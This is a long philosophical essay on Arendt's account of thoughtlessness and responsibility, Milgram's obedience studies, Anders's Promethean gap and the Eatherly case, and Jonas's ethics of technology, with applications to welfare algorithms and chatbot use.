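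There is little reason, however, to think that a neural network defies description in the way Schrödinger thought the atomic world did. It may be too complicated for anyone to take in whole, in which case people could still learn parts of it. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. According to *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian news site 72news.ru, Kim picked out several concepts in AlphaZero's play that were new to human players and checked that a weaker network could learn them. She then showed grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had used these concepts. The grandmasters became more accurate at solving such problems, and their comments suggested that they partly understood them.

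Mario Krenn, a physicist at Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. He finds this unacceptable and hopes that other tools, perhaps neural networks themselves, will break these solutions into pieces that people can manage. Kim does not promise this on the basis of her chess experiment. She admits that chess problems have no obvious counterpart in science, and that a scientist would hardly be satisfied with solving problems by a method she could not explain to her colleagues.

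## Arendt on thoughtlessness, judging and personal responsibility

In 1961 Arendt went to Jerusalem to report for The New Yorker on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Israeli agents had captured him in Argentina the year before. Eichmann knew where the trains were going and what happened to the passengers when they arrived. Nothing he faced was as hard to understand as quantum theory, which a physicist may be unable to put into ordinary words. Yet Arendt concluded that he had never stopped to ask himself what he was doing. She called this thoughtlessness, and spent much of her last decade trying to work out what he had failed to do.

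### What Arendt claimed about Eichmann

Arendt published her report as a book, *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, in 1963. She attributed Eichmann's crimes to "sheer thoughtlessness", which she distinguished sharply from stupidity, according to Public Seminar's *Arendt, Eichmann and Thoughtlessness* (2015). She wrote that he had no motives at all apart from "an extraordinary diligence in personal advancement" (quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *I Was Just Following Orders*, 2011). She later recalled an exchange from his police interrogation. The interrogator suggested that Nazi directives telling officials to avoid unnecessary hardships sounded ironic when the people concerned were going to certain death, but Eichmann did not see what he meant.

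The legal philosopher David Luban explains in *Arendt After Jerusalem* that Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil" described Eichmann's shallowness, and that she regarded the murder of the Jews as unprecedented, though some readers thought she was calling it commonplace. She did not think every Nazi was like Eichmann, and described defendants at the later Auschwitz trials as sadists. She also rejected Eichmann's claim to have been a small cog in a machine, and agreed with the court that he should hang.

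Arendt's view seems to excuse Eichmann, because if he never realised what he was doing, he may have lacked the knowledge that blame requires. But John, who started the treadmill by mistake, did not know a fact about the button, whereas Eichmann knew the facts and failed to see that mass murder was wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of moral ignorance excuses anyone. Arendt thought it did not, because if thinking has anything to do with telling right from wrong, we can demand it of every sane person, however clever or ignorant.

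There is some reason to distrust Arendt's first impression of Eichmann. Formosa, in *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises*, points out that she had already described thoughtlessness as a mass phenomenon in *The Human Condition*. She had also written to a friend about Eichmann's emptiness months before she saw him. In her defence, Luban observes that the trial made her give up her earlier theory that totalitarian evil was "radical", so she was not simply confirming what she already believed.

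### Thinking as a conversation with oneself

In *Thinking and Moral Considerations* (1971), Arendt separated thinking from knowing. Someone who wants to know something looks for a true answer and can stop when she has it, whereas someone who thinks asks what a thing means. Comment's *Thoughtlessness, Sloth, and the Call to Think* traces this distinction to Kant, who separated the intellect from reason. A railway official who works out how many wagons a deportation needs is calculating, perhaps very well. He begins to think, in Arendt's sense, when he asks himself what it means to put people into those wagons.

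Arendt followed Socrates and Plato in describing thinking as a silent dialogue between me and myself. Thinking interrupts whatever else people are doing, because they have to withdraw from the things and people around them to consider them. It also gives them nothing they can permanently rely on. Arendt compared it to the veil of Penelope, who unpicked her weaving each night so that she would never finish it, and so she did not expect thinking to produce a moral code or a final definition of good and evil.

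In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 lecture that The Montréal Review reprinted in 2023, Arendt explained how thinking could keep people from doing wrong even though it is so inconclusive. In her experience, the respectable people with the firmest moral standards were the first to go over to the Nazis. They exchanged one set of rules for another about as easily as changing their table manners. Those who refused to take part asked whether they could go on living with themselves afterwards. They would not murder because they did not want to live with a murderer. In ordinary times nobody notices this habit of self-examination. But in *Our Concern With Ourselves*, Berkowitz reads Arendt as saying that when everyone else is joining in, a thinking person's refusal becomes conspicuous and so becomes a kind of action.

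This test depends on what a person can live with, and a fanatic may be quite content with himself. Martin Heidegger, Arendt's teacher, thought more about thinking than almost anyone in the twentieth century, yet he joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Her evidence comes mostly from observing people she knew, and later research on a related group does not fit it very well. When the sociologists Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed people who had rescued Jews, most said they had decided to help within minutes. Arendt could answer that a long habit of self-examination had prepared them to decide quickly. But many of them spoke of pity, or of what their church or family expected, and she had thought standards learned in that way unreliable.

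### Judging from other people's standpoints

Arendt distinguished thinking, which deals in generalities, from judging, which concerns a particular case. She meant to write a book about judging, but she died in December 1975 with only the title page typed. The fullest account she left is in *Lectures on Kant's Political Philosophy* (1982), her notes for a course she gave in 1970. In them she held that people do not reach judgements by deduction or induction. Anyone who accepts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man must accept that Socrates is mortal, but no such argument will establish that a particular remark was cruel.

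A person can consider a case from other people's standpoints. Kant called this an enlarged way of thinking, and Arendt described it as training one's imagination "to go visiting". The person sets aside her own interests and asks how the matter would look to someone in different circumstances. The more standpoints she considers, the more impartial she becomes. Arendt did not think impartiality required a position above the dispute.

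Arendt warned that imagining oneself in another person's position is not the same as empathy. A person who merely adopted others' feelings would be exchanging her own prejudices for theirs. In lectures from the mid-1960s, Arendt gave the example of looking at a slum dwelling and imagining how she would feel if she had to live there. She might judge it more harshly than the tenants did, since years without hope might have dulled their sense of how bad it was. On her account, Eichmann could not imagine himself in another person's position at all. Günther Anders, who wrote an open letter to Eichmann's son, also blamed a failure of imagination, but he thought the size of the crime helped cause that failure.

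Arendt describes imagining another person's standpoint as visiting, but the visitor may get that standpoint wrong. Kant compared his judgements with the possible judgements of others, not their actual ones, and he knew London and Italy only from books. But he also believed that people cannot think well unless they can publish their thoughts and let others examine them. An official who imagines poverty should therefore find out what poor people say about it, which Arendt's image of visiting makes easy to forget.

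People may also judge well and still not know what to do. Kant greatly admired the French Revolution as a spectator but condemned the people who carried it out, because he thought revolution was always unjust. Arendt saw this conflict and remarked that Kant tells people how to take others into account, but not how to join with them to act.

### Why nobody is only a cog

Defendants in the postwar trials often said that if they had not done the job, somebody else would have. In her 1964 lecture, Arendt conceded that this is true from the standpoint of political science. A bureaucracy works only if its officials are replaceable, and someone explaining how it functions may reasonably describe them as cogs. But a court tries an individual. If a defendant says he was only a cog, the court can ask why he became one or remained one.

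The system still matters to the court, but as a circumstance. Arendt compared it to poverty, which may lessen the blame for a crime without excusing it. She also objected to spreading the blame over a whole nation, because "where all are guilty, no one is". A government may have to answer politically for what its predecessors did, but guilt in her view belongs only to individuals. (How blame divides among the many people who contribute to one outcome is a further question.)

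Other officials said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. Arendt replied that those who choose the lesser evil quickly forget they have chosen an evil. The Nazis introduced their measures against Jews gradually, and people accepted each one on the grounds that refusing would make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible.

Arendt thought the excuse of obedience confuses adults with children. A child who refuses to obey is helpless, but when enough adults refuse, their leader becomes helpless. An adult who carries out orders therefore supports the person who gives them. At the end of *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, she imagined the judges telling Eichmann that "in politics obedience and support are the same". She wanted courts to ask such defendants why they had given their support instead of why they had obeyed.

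Arendt's claim that people supported totalitarian rule rather than obeyed it is compatible with her portrait of Eichmann, because support, in her sense, depends on what people's conduct does. A guard who has no opinion about a camp still supports it by helping to keep it running. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014) raises the difficulty that it may seem strange to say people did not obey if totalitarian rule had turned them into unthinking puppets.

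Arendt's argument is strong against officials who could have left but weaker against people under threat. She quoted Mary McCarthy, who said that a man with a gun who orders you to kill your friend is only tempting you. Arendt accepted that such a threat may legally excuse the killing but denied that it morally justifies it. That may be right about killing a friend, but by the same reasoning, anyone who pays taxes to a dictator to avoid prison supports him. Arendt needed to distinguish degrees of support but did not. She did accept that people with no power at all cannot take political responsibility for what their country does, though they can still refuse to take part.

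### An official who signs what a system recommends

Suppose a city welfare office uses a computer system to compare claims with other records and recommend which payments to stop. An official signs about two hundred of these decisions a week. One concerns a woman who failed to report a change of address, and the system has marked her claim as probable fraud.

If the official says that a colleague would sign in her place, she is probably right, but that does not explain why she signs. She also cannot say that the system decided, because the payments stop only when someone signs. By signing, she contributes to the policy, whatever she thinks of it.

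To think, she would first have to stop, which her workload discourages. She ought to ask how often the system is wrong, but that question is about knowledge. Thinking in Arendt's sense would mean asking what she is doing when she takes away a family's rent money based on a file she has not read, and whether she is willing to be the person who does that. She might conclude that she can keep working there but can no longer sign files she has not read.

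Thinking would not tell her whether this claimant committed fraud. To judge that, she would consider how the case looks to the claimant, who may have moved in a hurry and missed a letter. She would also consider the views of another claimant who reported everything and received less, and of an auditor who has to treat like cases alike. None of these views settles the matter for her, and she may still decide that the claimant hid the move on purpose. But she will have judged the claimant's own case, whereas the system only grouped the claimant with people who have similar records.

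Arendt gives her less help in deciding what to do about the other hundred and ninety-nine files. Kant thought that an army officer must obey his orders but may publish his criticisms of them as a scholar. Arendt's lecture implies that, by obeying, such an officer still supports what he criticises. In a dictatorship that may be a good reason to leave. A welfare official in a democracy can complain to her superiors, the press or the courts, and she may do more good by staying. Arendt's argument against choosing the lesser evil is based on a state whose laws were criminal, so it does not show that this official should resign.

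### The Argentine recordings

Arendt may have been wrong about Eichmann himself. In 1957, while hiding in Argentina, Eichmann recorded long conversations with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Arendt had read only the extracts from them printed in *Life* magazine. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), Bettina Stangneth drew on the recordings, the full transcripts and Eichmann's manuscripts to show that he was a proud and committed Nazi. He told Sassen's circle that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed 10.3 million Jews. Luban reports that Stangneth concludes Eichmann was largely acting when he appeared as a dull functionary in the Jerusalem courtroom, and that Arendt was deceived.

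Luban doubts this and suggests that Eichmann was a moral chameleon who took his opinions from whoever was around him, so that he was a fanatic among Nazis and a humble official in front of judges. If so, both versions were equally unreal. In Argentina, before he had a court to persuade, Eichmann also called himself a little cog, which gives Luban's suggestion some support. But he may already have been preparing a defence.

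Almost anything Eichmann said would fit the chameleon theory, so his conduct is a better guide. In July 1944, after Hungary's regent had halted the deportations, Eichmann's men secretly sent another trainload of more than a thousand people to Auschwitz. That autumn, when Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the deportations to stop, Eichmann resisted. A man who simply matched his surroundings would have changed along with his superiors. Arendt knew about Himmler's orders and argued that Eichmann resisted because he took Hitler's will for the law, so an order to stop the killing looked illegal to him. This is possible, but such devotion is close to the conviction she said he lacked.

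Many ideologues are probably thoughtless too, in the sense that they have never examined their beliefs, and someone might defend Arendt on this ground. But if the word covers both the bored clerk and the enthusiast, it no longer explains why either of them took part.

### What Milgram's volunteers were doing

In 1961 and 1962 the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram seemed to show that ordinary people would do terrible things when told to. He recruited men from around New Haven for a supposed study of memory. Each man read out word pairs to a learner in the next room and, whenever the learner made a mistake, pressed the next of thirty switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. When a man hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set prompts, starting with a request to continue and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". In the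 first version Milgram published, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts.

Milgram thought the participants who obeyed had stopped seeing themselves as responsible and had become instruments of the experimenter. He believed this supported Arendt. But obedience varied greatly with the setup. With the learner in the same room, 16 of 40 participants continued to the highest shock. When two other "teachers", also actors, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 did. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, all 20 men stopped.

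The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the men continued as long as they identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping science, and stopped when they identified more with the learner. On this view, the men were not following orders blindly. Haslam and Reicher point out that the last prompt is the only one that is plainly an order, and that it works badly. In Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication of the study, which stopped at 150 volts, nobody who heard the last prompt went on.

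That result is weaker than it looks, because only people who had already refused three times heard the last prompt. Haslam, Reicher and a colleague therefore ran an online study in which each participant received only one kind of prompt. Participants had to choose insulting words for groups that became more and more likeable. They continued longer when the prompt appealed to the needs of the research than when it said they had no choice. Choosing a rude word is much less serious than electrocuting someone, so the study supports Haslam and Reicher's account of the prompts better than it supports their account of atrocity.

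If they are right, Arendt was wise to ask defendants why they had given their support. Her account of thoughtlessness fits the evidence less well. Many of the men in Milgram's experiments sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter, and 14 of the first 40 broke into nervous laughter. Many of them kept pressing the switches even though they seem to have begun the inner conversation that she thought would hold people back.

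### What survives without Eichmann

Luban maintains that Arendt's philosophy does not depend on Eichmann, since one man's character cannot prove or refute an argument about thinking. This is certainly true of her argument about cogs and obedience, because a convinced Nazi who organised the trains supported the murders at least as much as an indifferent one. But Luban admits that some of Arendt's other conclusions would be weaker if she misjudged Eichmann, especially her claim that this new kind of criminal could hardly know that he was doing wrong.

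There are also better examples than Eichmann of ordinary people committing such crimes. The historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942, before ordering them to shoot some 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, their commander offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward at first. Browning's policemen confirm that killers need not be monsters or fanatics. But many of them were sickened by the killing, and Browning attributes much of their conduct to not wanting to let their comrades down. Thoughtlessness is therefore at most one of several reasons ordinary people take part in murder.

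### Borrowing the idea for generative AI

Figueroa (2026), in *I Am, But Do I Think?*, applies Arendt's idea of thoughtlessness to people who let chatbots write for them. She accepts that the Argentine recordings refute Arendt's portrait of Eichmann, but keeps "Arendt's Eichmann" as a cautionary tale. She does not object to using a chatbot to test one's ideas, but worries that people who hand over their essays, speeches and even emails will come to think their own minds inferior and use them less. She warns that this weakening may lead them to accept immoral tasks from an employer and contribute to distant deaths from their desks.

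Figueroa offers no data for this chain of events. Her evidence that people are giving up on their own thinking is a remark by an internet forum user who felt that language models often explained things better than he or she could. Arendt's distinctions also count against Figueroa's argument. Composing an email is not thinking in Arendt's sense, so a manager can have a chatbot draft a dismissal letter and still lie awake wondering whether to send it. Doing one's own writing doesn't offer much protection against thoughtlessness either. Luban notes that Eichmann, whom Arendt considered thoughtless, sometimes wrote eighty pages a day in prison.

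Figueroa also cites Bess Kalb's *ChatGPT is the banality of evil* (March 2026) on the harmful advice that chatbots can give. This applies Arendt's charge of thoughtlessness to the machine instead of the user, and it fits the machine less well. Arendt blamed Eichmann for not thinking because she believed that any sane person can think. If a chatbot cannot think, its bad advice is a reason to question the people who built and released it.

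So far both uses rest on analogy. To show more, researchers would have to test whether people who routinely let a chatbot draft their decisions are less likely than others to notice or refuse a wrongful instruction. Most experiments on reliance on machines test only whether people catch the machine's mistakes.

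## Anders on making what we cannot imagine or feel

Arendt thought that any sane person could stop and ask himself what he was doing. Günther Anders, her husband from 1929 to 1937, thought that a person could ask this sincerely and still be unable to take in the answer if the deed was large enough. Anders had studied under Husserl and Heidegger before he fled Germany in 1933. In American exile he worked in a Hollywood costume factory, and *Appetite for destruction* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2019) reports that he later conceded he could not have formulated his philosophy of technology without that job. He published the first volume of his main work in German in 1956, but a complete English translation of that volume, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, did not appear until December 2025.

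### The Promethean gap

In Anders's view, people's power to make and destroy things has grown enormously, while their imagination, feelings and sense of responsibility have hardly changed. He called the distance between them the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists the four forms of the gap that Anders distinguished: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the machine and the human body. Anders compared the gap to Marx's idea that a society's culture lags behind its economy, but he thought Marx had noticed only one case of a much more general gap.

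In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders wrote that earlier generations took it for granted that imagination exceeds reality. Goethe's Faust had boundless longings and suffered because his knowledge and power could not match them. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), Anders called modern people inverted Fausts, because they know and produce more than they can imagine or feel.

By Anders's rough estimate, a person can at best repent the murder of one man and may be able to imagine ten deaths, but destroying a hundred thousand people causes him "no difficulties whatsoever". Someone who means to kill a neighbour can picture the body and the widow, and this may stop him. If he cannot picture the result, he feels no horror and nothing in him resists. Anders concluded that the larger the deed, the weaker the inhibition. He called a stimulus that is too big to produce a reaction "supra-liminal",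 by analogy with a subliminal one, which is too small. He also remarked that people who would refuse to shake hands with a murderer would gladly shake hands with a man who had bombed a city.

Anders made two separate claims, that feeling stops growing after the first few victims and that it shrinks as the numbers rise. In support of the second, he wrote that people have fewer scruples about shooting a hundred men than about murdering one. The policemen at Józefów are evidence against him, since the massacre sickened many of them. But they shot their victims at close range, so a bomber crew differs from them in distance as well as in the number of people it kills. Anders knew that distance and the division of labour made killing easier, and he described how many specialists could each work conscientiously on one part of a monstrous whole. But he gave no way to tell how much of the missing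 horror was due to the number of dead.

The gap between machine and body produces what Anders called Promethean shame. People compare themselves with their own products, which are faster, more exact and easier to improve, and feel ashamed that they were born instead of made. Anders described a friend who hid his hands behind his back at an exhibition of machines in California in 1942. According to Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism*, the idea is that people who admire machines in this way begin to judge themselves by mechanical standards, which they can never fully meet. Anders also thought that workers longed to overcome their bodies' limits to keep up with production. The friend's gesture is weak evidence for a condition of the whole age, since he may have hidden his hands for other reasons.

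### Why the bomb is not a means

For Anders, a means disappears into its end once that end is reached. The effects of a hydrogen bomb would be greater than any end it was supposed to serve, and would destroy that end along with the world in which people had ends at all. He told his readers not to let anyone persuade them to call the bomb a means. The word makes it sound like an ordinary product, which manufacturers can make, like toothpaste, without consulting the public.

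Anders did not accept that the bomb existed only to deter. He said that nobody had ever made a product whose only use was to remain unused, and that the Americans had already used the bomb at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also refused to call the test explosions experiments, because an experiment stays inside the laboratory. In March 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill.

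Anders's definition of a means fits a war in which the great powers use most of their arsenals, but it does not fit Hiroshima. The American government wanted Japan to surrender, and the bombs did not destroy that goal, whatever part they played in the surrender. Anders told those who wanted to discuss tactical uses of atomic weapons that no political situation now existed apart from these weapons. If so, nobody could count on using only one. This argument is more persuasive because it concerns escalation rather than the meaning of the word "means".

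### Looking into instruments

Kant asked people to act only on maxims that they could will as a universal law. Anders extended the test to equipment, arguing that people should own and use only things whose built-in maxims they could adopt as their own. He admitted that it sounds strange to say things have maxims, but he thought it described the facts. When people deal with one another through instruments, they treat each other as the instrument does, whatever their private motives. A high official in the atomic field who searched his conscience would probably find nothing very wicked there. Anders advised him to examine his weapons instead, and compared what the official would find there to Herostratus, who burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to become famous.

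A landmine is a simpler case. It injures whoever steps on it, including the farmer who ploughs the field ten years after the war. The officer who lays it may wish the farmer no harm, but by laying it he accepts a rule under which the farmer may lose a leg. Anders's test works well here because a mine does only one thing. Kitchen knives and computers have no single maxim, so the user's intentions still matter a great deal.

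### Nobody is an expert on the end of the world

Like Arendt, Anders denied that experts had special authority over nuclear weapons, but for a different reason. He argued that generals and presidents cannot imagine the end of the world any better than anyone else, so everyone is equally incompetent when it is at stake. He mocked the idea that there could be "clerics of the Apocalypse", and thought that specialisation had also made people passive. Citizens hear that the atomic question belongs to politicians and the military and that ordinary people may not meddle in it. They soon conclude that they do not have to, and then that they need not even be afraid. According to van Munster and Sylvest, Anders replied that citizens are the "res publica", so anyone who accuses them of meddling is accusing them of interfering in their own business.

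The conclusion does not need so strong a premise. A radar engineer knows things about false alarms that most voters do not, and her knowledge matters even if she cannot picture a burning city. Citizens have a right to be heard about a danger that could kill them, whether or not experts are equally helpless.

Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, objects to the word "everyone" for a different reason. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. But if the trouble lies in the human constitution, it is hard to ask who orders the weapons and who profits from them. Dawsey suspects that Anders blamed machinery for what capitalism had done. Capitalism is an incomplete explanation, since the Soviet Union built the bomb too. Still, the Promethean gap does not describe a company director who approves a dangerous product for the money, even though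 she may imagine the consequences perfectly well.

### Exercises for the imagination

Anders's remedy was to train the moral imagination until it could take in what people do. He compared this to spiritual exercises. The first thought of the day should be "Atom". People should learn to treat later generations as neighbours, since present actions already reach them. They should also have the courage to be afraid. He rejected the cliché that his contemporaries lived in an age of fear, and thought they could not produce nearly enough of it. (Jonas later gave fear a different task, as a guide to what people ought to protect.)

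Anders did not know whether the exercises would work. He admitted that emotional capacity might have fixed limits, but he thought that only repeated attempts could settle the matter, and that a moralist must demand the attempt in any case. He deliberately exaggerated in his writing to shock readers into making the effort. By the mid-1980s he had concluded that most people were happy not to imagine the consequences of what they did, and he began to consider violence against those who commanded nuclear weapons. Van Munster and Sylvest, who otherwise admire him, call this a severe intellectual, moral and political failure.

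### The case of Claude Eatherly

On 6 August 1945, a twenty-six-year-old American pilot named Claude Eatherly flew a weather plane over Hiroshima, saw that the target was clear and signalled to the bomber behind him to go ahead. After the war he worked for an oil company in Houston. According to Robert Jungk's foreword to Eatherly and Anders's *Burning Conscience* (1962), Eatherly then had nightmares about people burning, sent money to Hiroshima, tried to kill himself in 1950, went to prison for forging a cheque and held up cashiers without robbing them. He was in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas, when Anders first wrote to him in June 1959.

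Anders told Eatherly that he had become "guiltlessly guilty", a condition that did not exist in earlier, less technical times. People can now take part, like screws in a machine, in actions whose effects they cannot see and would reject if they could. Anders believed Eatherly would never manage to repent, because nobody can repent 200,000 deaths. But Eatherly kept trying, and Anders found this consoling because it proved that a man who had functioned as a screw could keep his conscience alert. Anders compared him favourably with President Truman, who had said publicly that he felt no pangs of conscience. Anders thought the hold-ups were Eatherly's desperate way of getting society to recognise a guilt that it insisted on calling heroism.

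The letter departs from Anders's claim three years earlier that a mere participant in such an operation could no more have a conscience than a hand could be a coward. Eatherly seemed to him to have recovered his conscience. Bauer (2018) reads the case this way in *Schuldlos schuldig im Zeitalter technischer Fernwirkungen*, and argues that through remorse Eatherly became able to answer again for what he had done, although technical systems make individual responsibility almost impossible.

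"Guiltlessly" may be too generous. Two days before the mission, the naval officer William Parsons told the crews that the new bomb would probably knock out almost everything within three miles. Eatherly therefore had the essential information but lacked a picture of what it meant. This fits Anders's theory very well, but it weakens the excuse that Eatherly didn't know. His lack of control is a better excuse. Other planes were checking the weather over Kokura and Nagasaki, and if he had reported cloud, the bomb would probably have fallen on one of those cities. Like the man who hits someone during a seizure, he could owe the victims something without deserving much blame, and the money he sent to Hiroshima may have been an attempt to pay it.

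Anders also used Eatherly, and Bryden (1962) criticised him for it in *The Myth of Major Eatherly*, published in *The Spectator*. Bryden pointed out that Anders's second letter already asked for permission to publish the first, and that he offered to send a telegram to Japan in Eatherly's name. Anders and his allies declared Eatherly sane without having met him. Bryden thought they had turned a sick man into a cog in their own machine. He added that the other men on the mission had judged, on the information they had, that they should obey a terrible order, and that Anders denied their right to disagree with him by calling them automata. Bryden also distrusted the authorities, and asked why a voluntary patient could not leave the hospital when he chose.

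Eatherly's biography is doubtful. He had suffered a nervous breakdown in 1943, two years before Hiroshima. In 1964 the journalist William Bradford Huie published a book disputing much of Eatherly's story, including the idea that remorse explained his crimes. If Huie was right, Anders lost his best example. The argument about guilt does not depend on Eatherly, since an honest pilot in the same position would raise the same question, but the claim that people can recover their conscience after such a deed needs real examples.

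### We Sons of Eichmann

Anders saw Eatherly as the opposite of Eichmann, because Eatherly refused to use his orders as an excuse. In 1964 he addressed an open letter to Eichmann's son Klaus, which he published as *We Sons of Eichmann*. Just as Klaus had not chosen his father, other people had not chosen to live in a world of machines whose workings they could not imagine. Anders argued that in such a world anyone might help with mass murder without noticing or resisting. He traced the danger partly to the Promethean gap and partly to the whole world turning into a machine, with people as its parts, raw material or waste.

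The letter does not excuse the father, though it is easy to read it that way. Political Theology insists that Anders never excused anyone, himself included, and he did think that people who know they cannot picture the results of their work have been warned. But his theory is about failing to feel horror at results one did not intend, so it fits a railway clerk better than Eichmann. If the Argentine recordings show what Eichmann really thought, he wanted the results, and picturing them more vividly might only have pleased him more.

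### What psychologists have found about large numbers

Anders called for a "Critique of Pure Feeling" that would measure the limits of the emotions. Psychologists have since tried something similar. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it killed 290,000. Participants seem to have valued each life less when more people were dying. But they may have been judging what share of the deaths the institute would prevent, a mistake about value that need not come from numbed feeling.

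Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic came closer to testing what people feel in a 2007 study. They paid people five dollars to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Slovic took such results to mean that numbers fail to arouse the feelings that move people to act, and may even dampen sympathy for one child.

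The result has not held up well. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reported a preregistered replication with about a thousand participants and found practically no difference in donations between the girl and the statistics. They also reanalysed the earlier studies and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. Their participants divided hypothetical money, whereas Small's gave real money, so the original effect may exist under some conditions. But the original result is no longer firm proof that people feel for one person but not for many.

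If people do feel less for many people than for one, they may be protecting themselves. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne tested this in 2011 by showing students either one child refugee from Darfur or eight. The students reported less compassion for the eight only when they expected to be asked for a donation. In a second experiment, only students who were good at controlling their emotions showed this drop. In a third, it appeared among students told to restrain their feelings but not among those told to let themselves feel. On this evidence, people feel less for many at least partly because they suppress their compassion when they expect it to be costly or overwhelming.

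Anders had noticed something similar in himself and others, and described how people try to feel an adequate fear, fail, and return to ordinary life embarrassed or even relieved. If Cameron and Payne are right, though, his remedy needs changing, because telling people to dread the end of the world every morning might lead them to shut the feeling out more firmly. Giving them a manageable task would work better, because they could then let themselves care.

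None of these experiments comes near the scale of the deeds that worried Anders. Perhaps people who can feel for eight children when they try still could not feel for 200,000 people. The experiments also studied donors, who did not cause the suffering, while Anders was writing about people who did. Psychologists can hardly test in a laboratory whether remorse grows with the number of people someone has killed.

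### Multiplying instead of feeling

It may not matter whether feeling can keep up. A health minister choosing between two vaccines needs only to care about one child and be able to multiply; she does not have to feel a hundred times more grief over the disease that kills a hundred times as many children. Institutions can then act on the answer even when nobody feels anything. Slovic himself concluded that people should not rely on their moral intuitions to stop genocide and should commit themselves in advance through laws and institutions. The 1963 test-ban treaty, for example, protects children whether or not anyone is thinking about them.

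Anders distrusted calculation. He complained that generals and politicians had handed their bad conscience to "electronic oracles", which worked out profits and losses and so made every loss look finite and acceptable. In his view, the machines found the best means to a goal, and nobody asked any longer whether the goal was right. Cold War planners did count casualties in "megadeaths", units of a million, and the arithmetic helped them to plan a nuclear war as well as to avoid one. This is a good reason to ask what a calculation is for, but it does not make the minister's sum less useful.

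Anders also denied that deaths could be added up, because each is unique. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that people cannot repent 200,000 deaths. If deaths do not add up, it is unclear what the larger repentance should correspond to. He could answer that every victim deserves separate mourning. At one minute each, mourning 200,000 people would take one person 139 days without sleep. Training could not remove that limit, but many mourners can share the work. The cenotaph in Hiroshima holds a register of the names of the dead, and the city adds to it every August.

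The political theorist Elke Schwarz applied Anders to artificial intelligence in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019). She warned that the capacity for moral responsibility may atrophy as people leave more to technology, and she recommended Anders's exercise of the moral imagination. Political Theology extends the comparison to systems that sort job applications, act as therapists or help make life-and-death decisions. People cannot match the speed or scale of these systems, so they may come to see their own slower ways of deciding as defects, a new form of Promethean shame. This interpretation of AI does not measure its effects. The gap also describes some uses much better than others, since a student who asks a chatbot to summarise an article can easily imagine the result.

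Anders's idea that we can make what we cannot imagine or feel is a better description of a programmer whose change to a welfare system stops payments to 50,000 families. If two per cent of these decisions are wrong, a thousand families lose their rent money by mistake. She will not feel each of those thousand losses, but she can work out the figure, and her office can require staff to hear from a family before stopping its payments. The figure alone will not make her care about the mistakes. Visiting one of the families might do more to make her care than trying to picture them all.

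## Jonas on responsibility when power reaches further than foresight

The programmer in the welfare office can at least work out how many families will lose their rent money by mistake. Hans Jonas was more concerned with consequences that nobody can predict, because they will fall on people not yet born, in circumstances nobody has seen before. Like Arendt and Anders, he had studied under Heidegger and left Germany in 1933. In his 1972 Los Angeles lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that human action had changed so much that ethics had to change too.

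### What earlier ethics took for granted

According to Jonas, all previous ethics shared three unspoken premises: that the human condition was fixed, that people could therefore readily tell what was good for human beings, and that human action, and with it responsibility, did not reach very far.

Jonas thought that all dealings with the non-human world, apart from medicine, had once been morally neutral. A fisherman in Sophocles' day did wrong if he cheated his partner or left a crewman to drown, but what he did to the sea raised no moral question, because he could not empty it. Jonas also pointed out that commandments such as loving one's neighbour concern people who are alive at the same time and deal with one another directly. People left the distant consequences of their actions to chance, fate or providence.

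People once did not need to know much to act well. Kant claimed that an ordinary person could tell what duty required without any science or philosophy. Aristotle asked for experience and a sense of the situation, but this too was knowledge of the here and now. Nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of an act that was well meant, well considered and well performed. Jonas thought this was fair, because people's foresight and power were both short in reach.

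Jonas's claim about all previous ethics is too sweeping. In 1874 the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that when a man lives cannot affect the value of his happiness, so people must consider future generations as well as their contemporaries. But Sidgwick did not have to ask whether his contemporaries might prevent any future generations from existing.

### What modern technology changed

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a good example of the change Jonas had in mind, though the evidence against them appeared only after his lecture. Chemists at General Motors developed them around 1928 to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators with ones that did not burn or harm people who breathed them. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

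Gas that leaks from a refrigerator in Ohio spreads around the planet, and nobody can gather it up. One common type lasts about a century. Arendt had already noticed that people could start natural processes they could not undo. One refrigerator makes little difference, but the gas from all of them accumulates, as Jonas said the effects of modern technology do. He thought people had discovered nature's vulnerability only through the damage they had done, and that they were now responsible for the whole biosphere.

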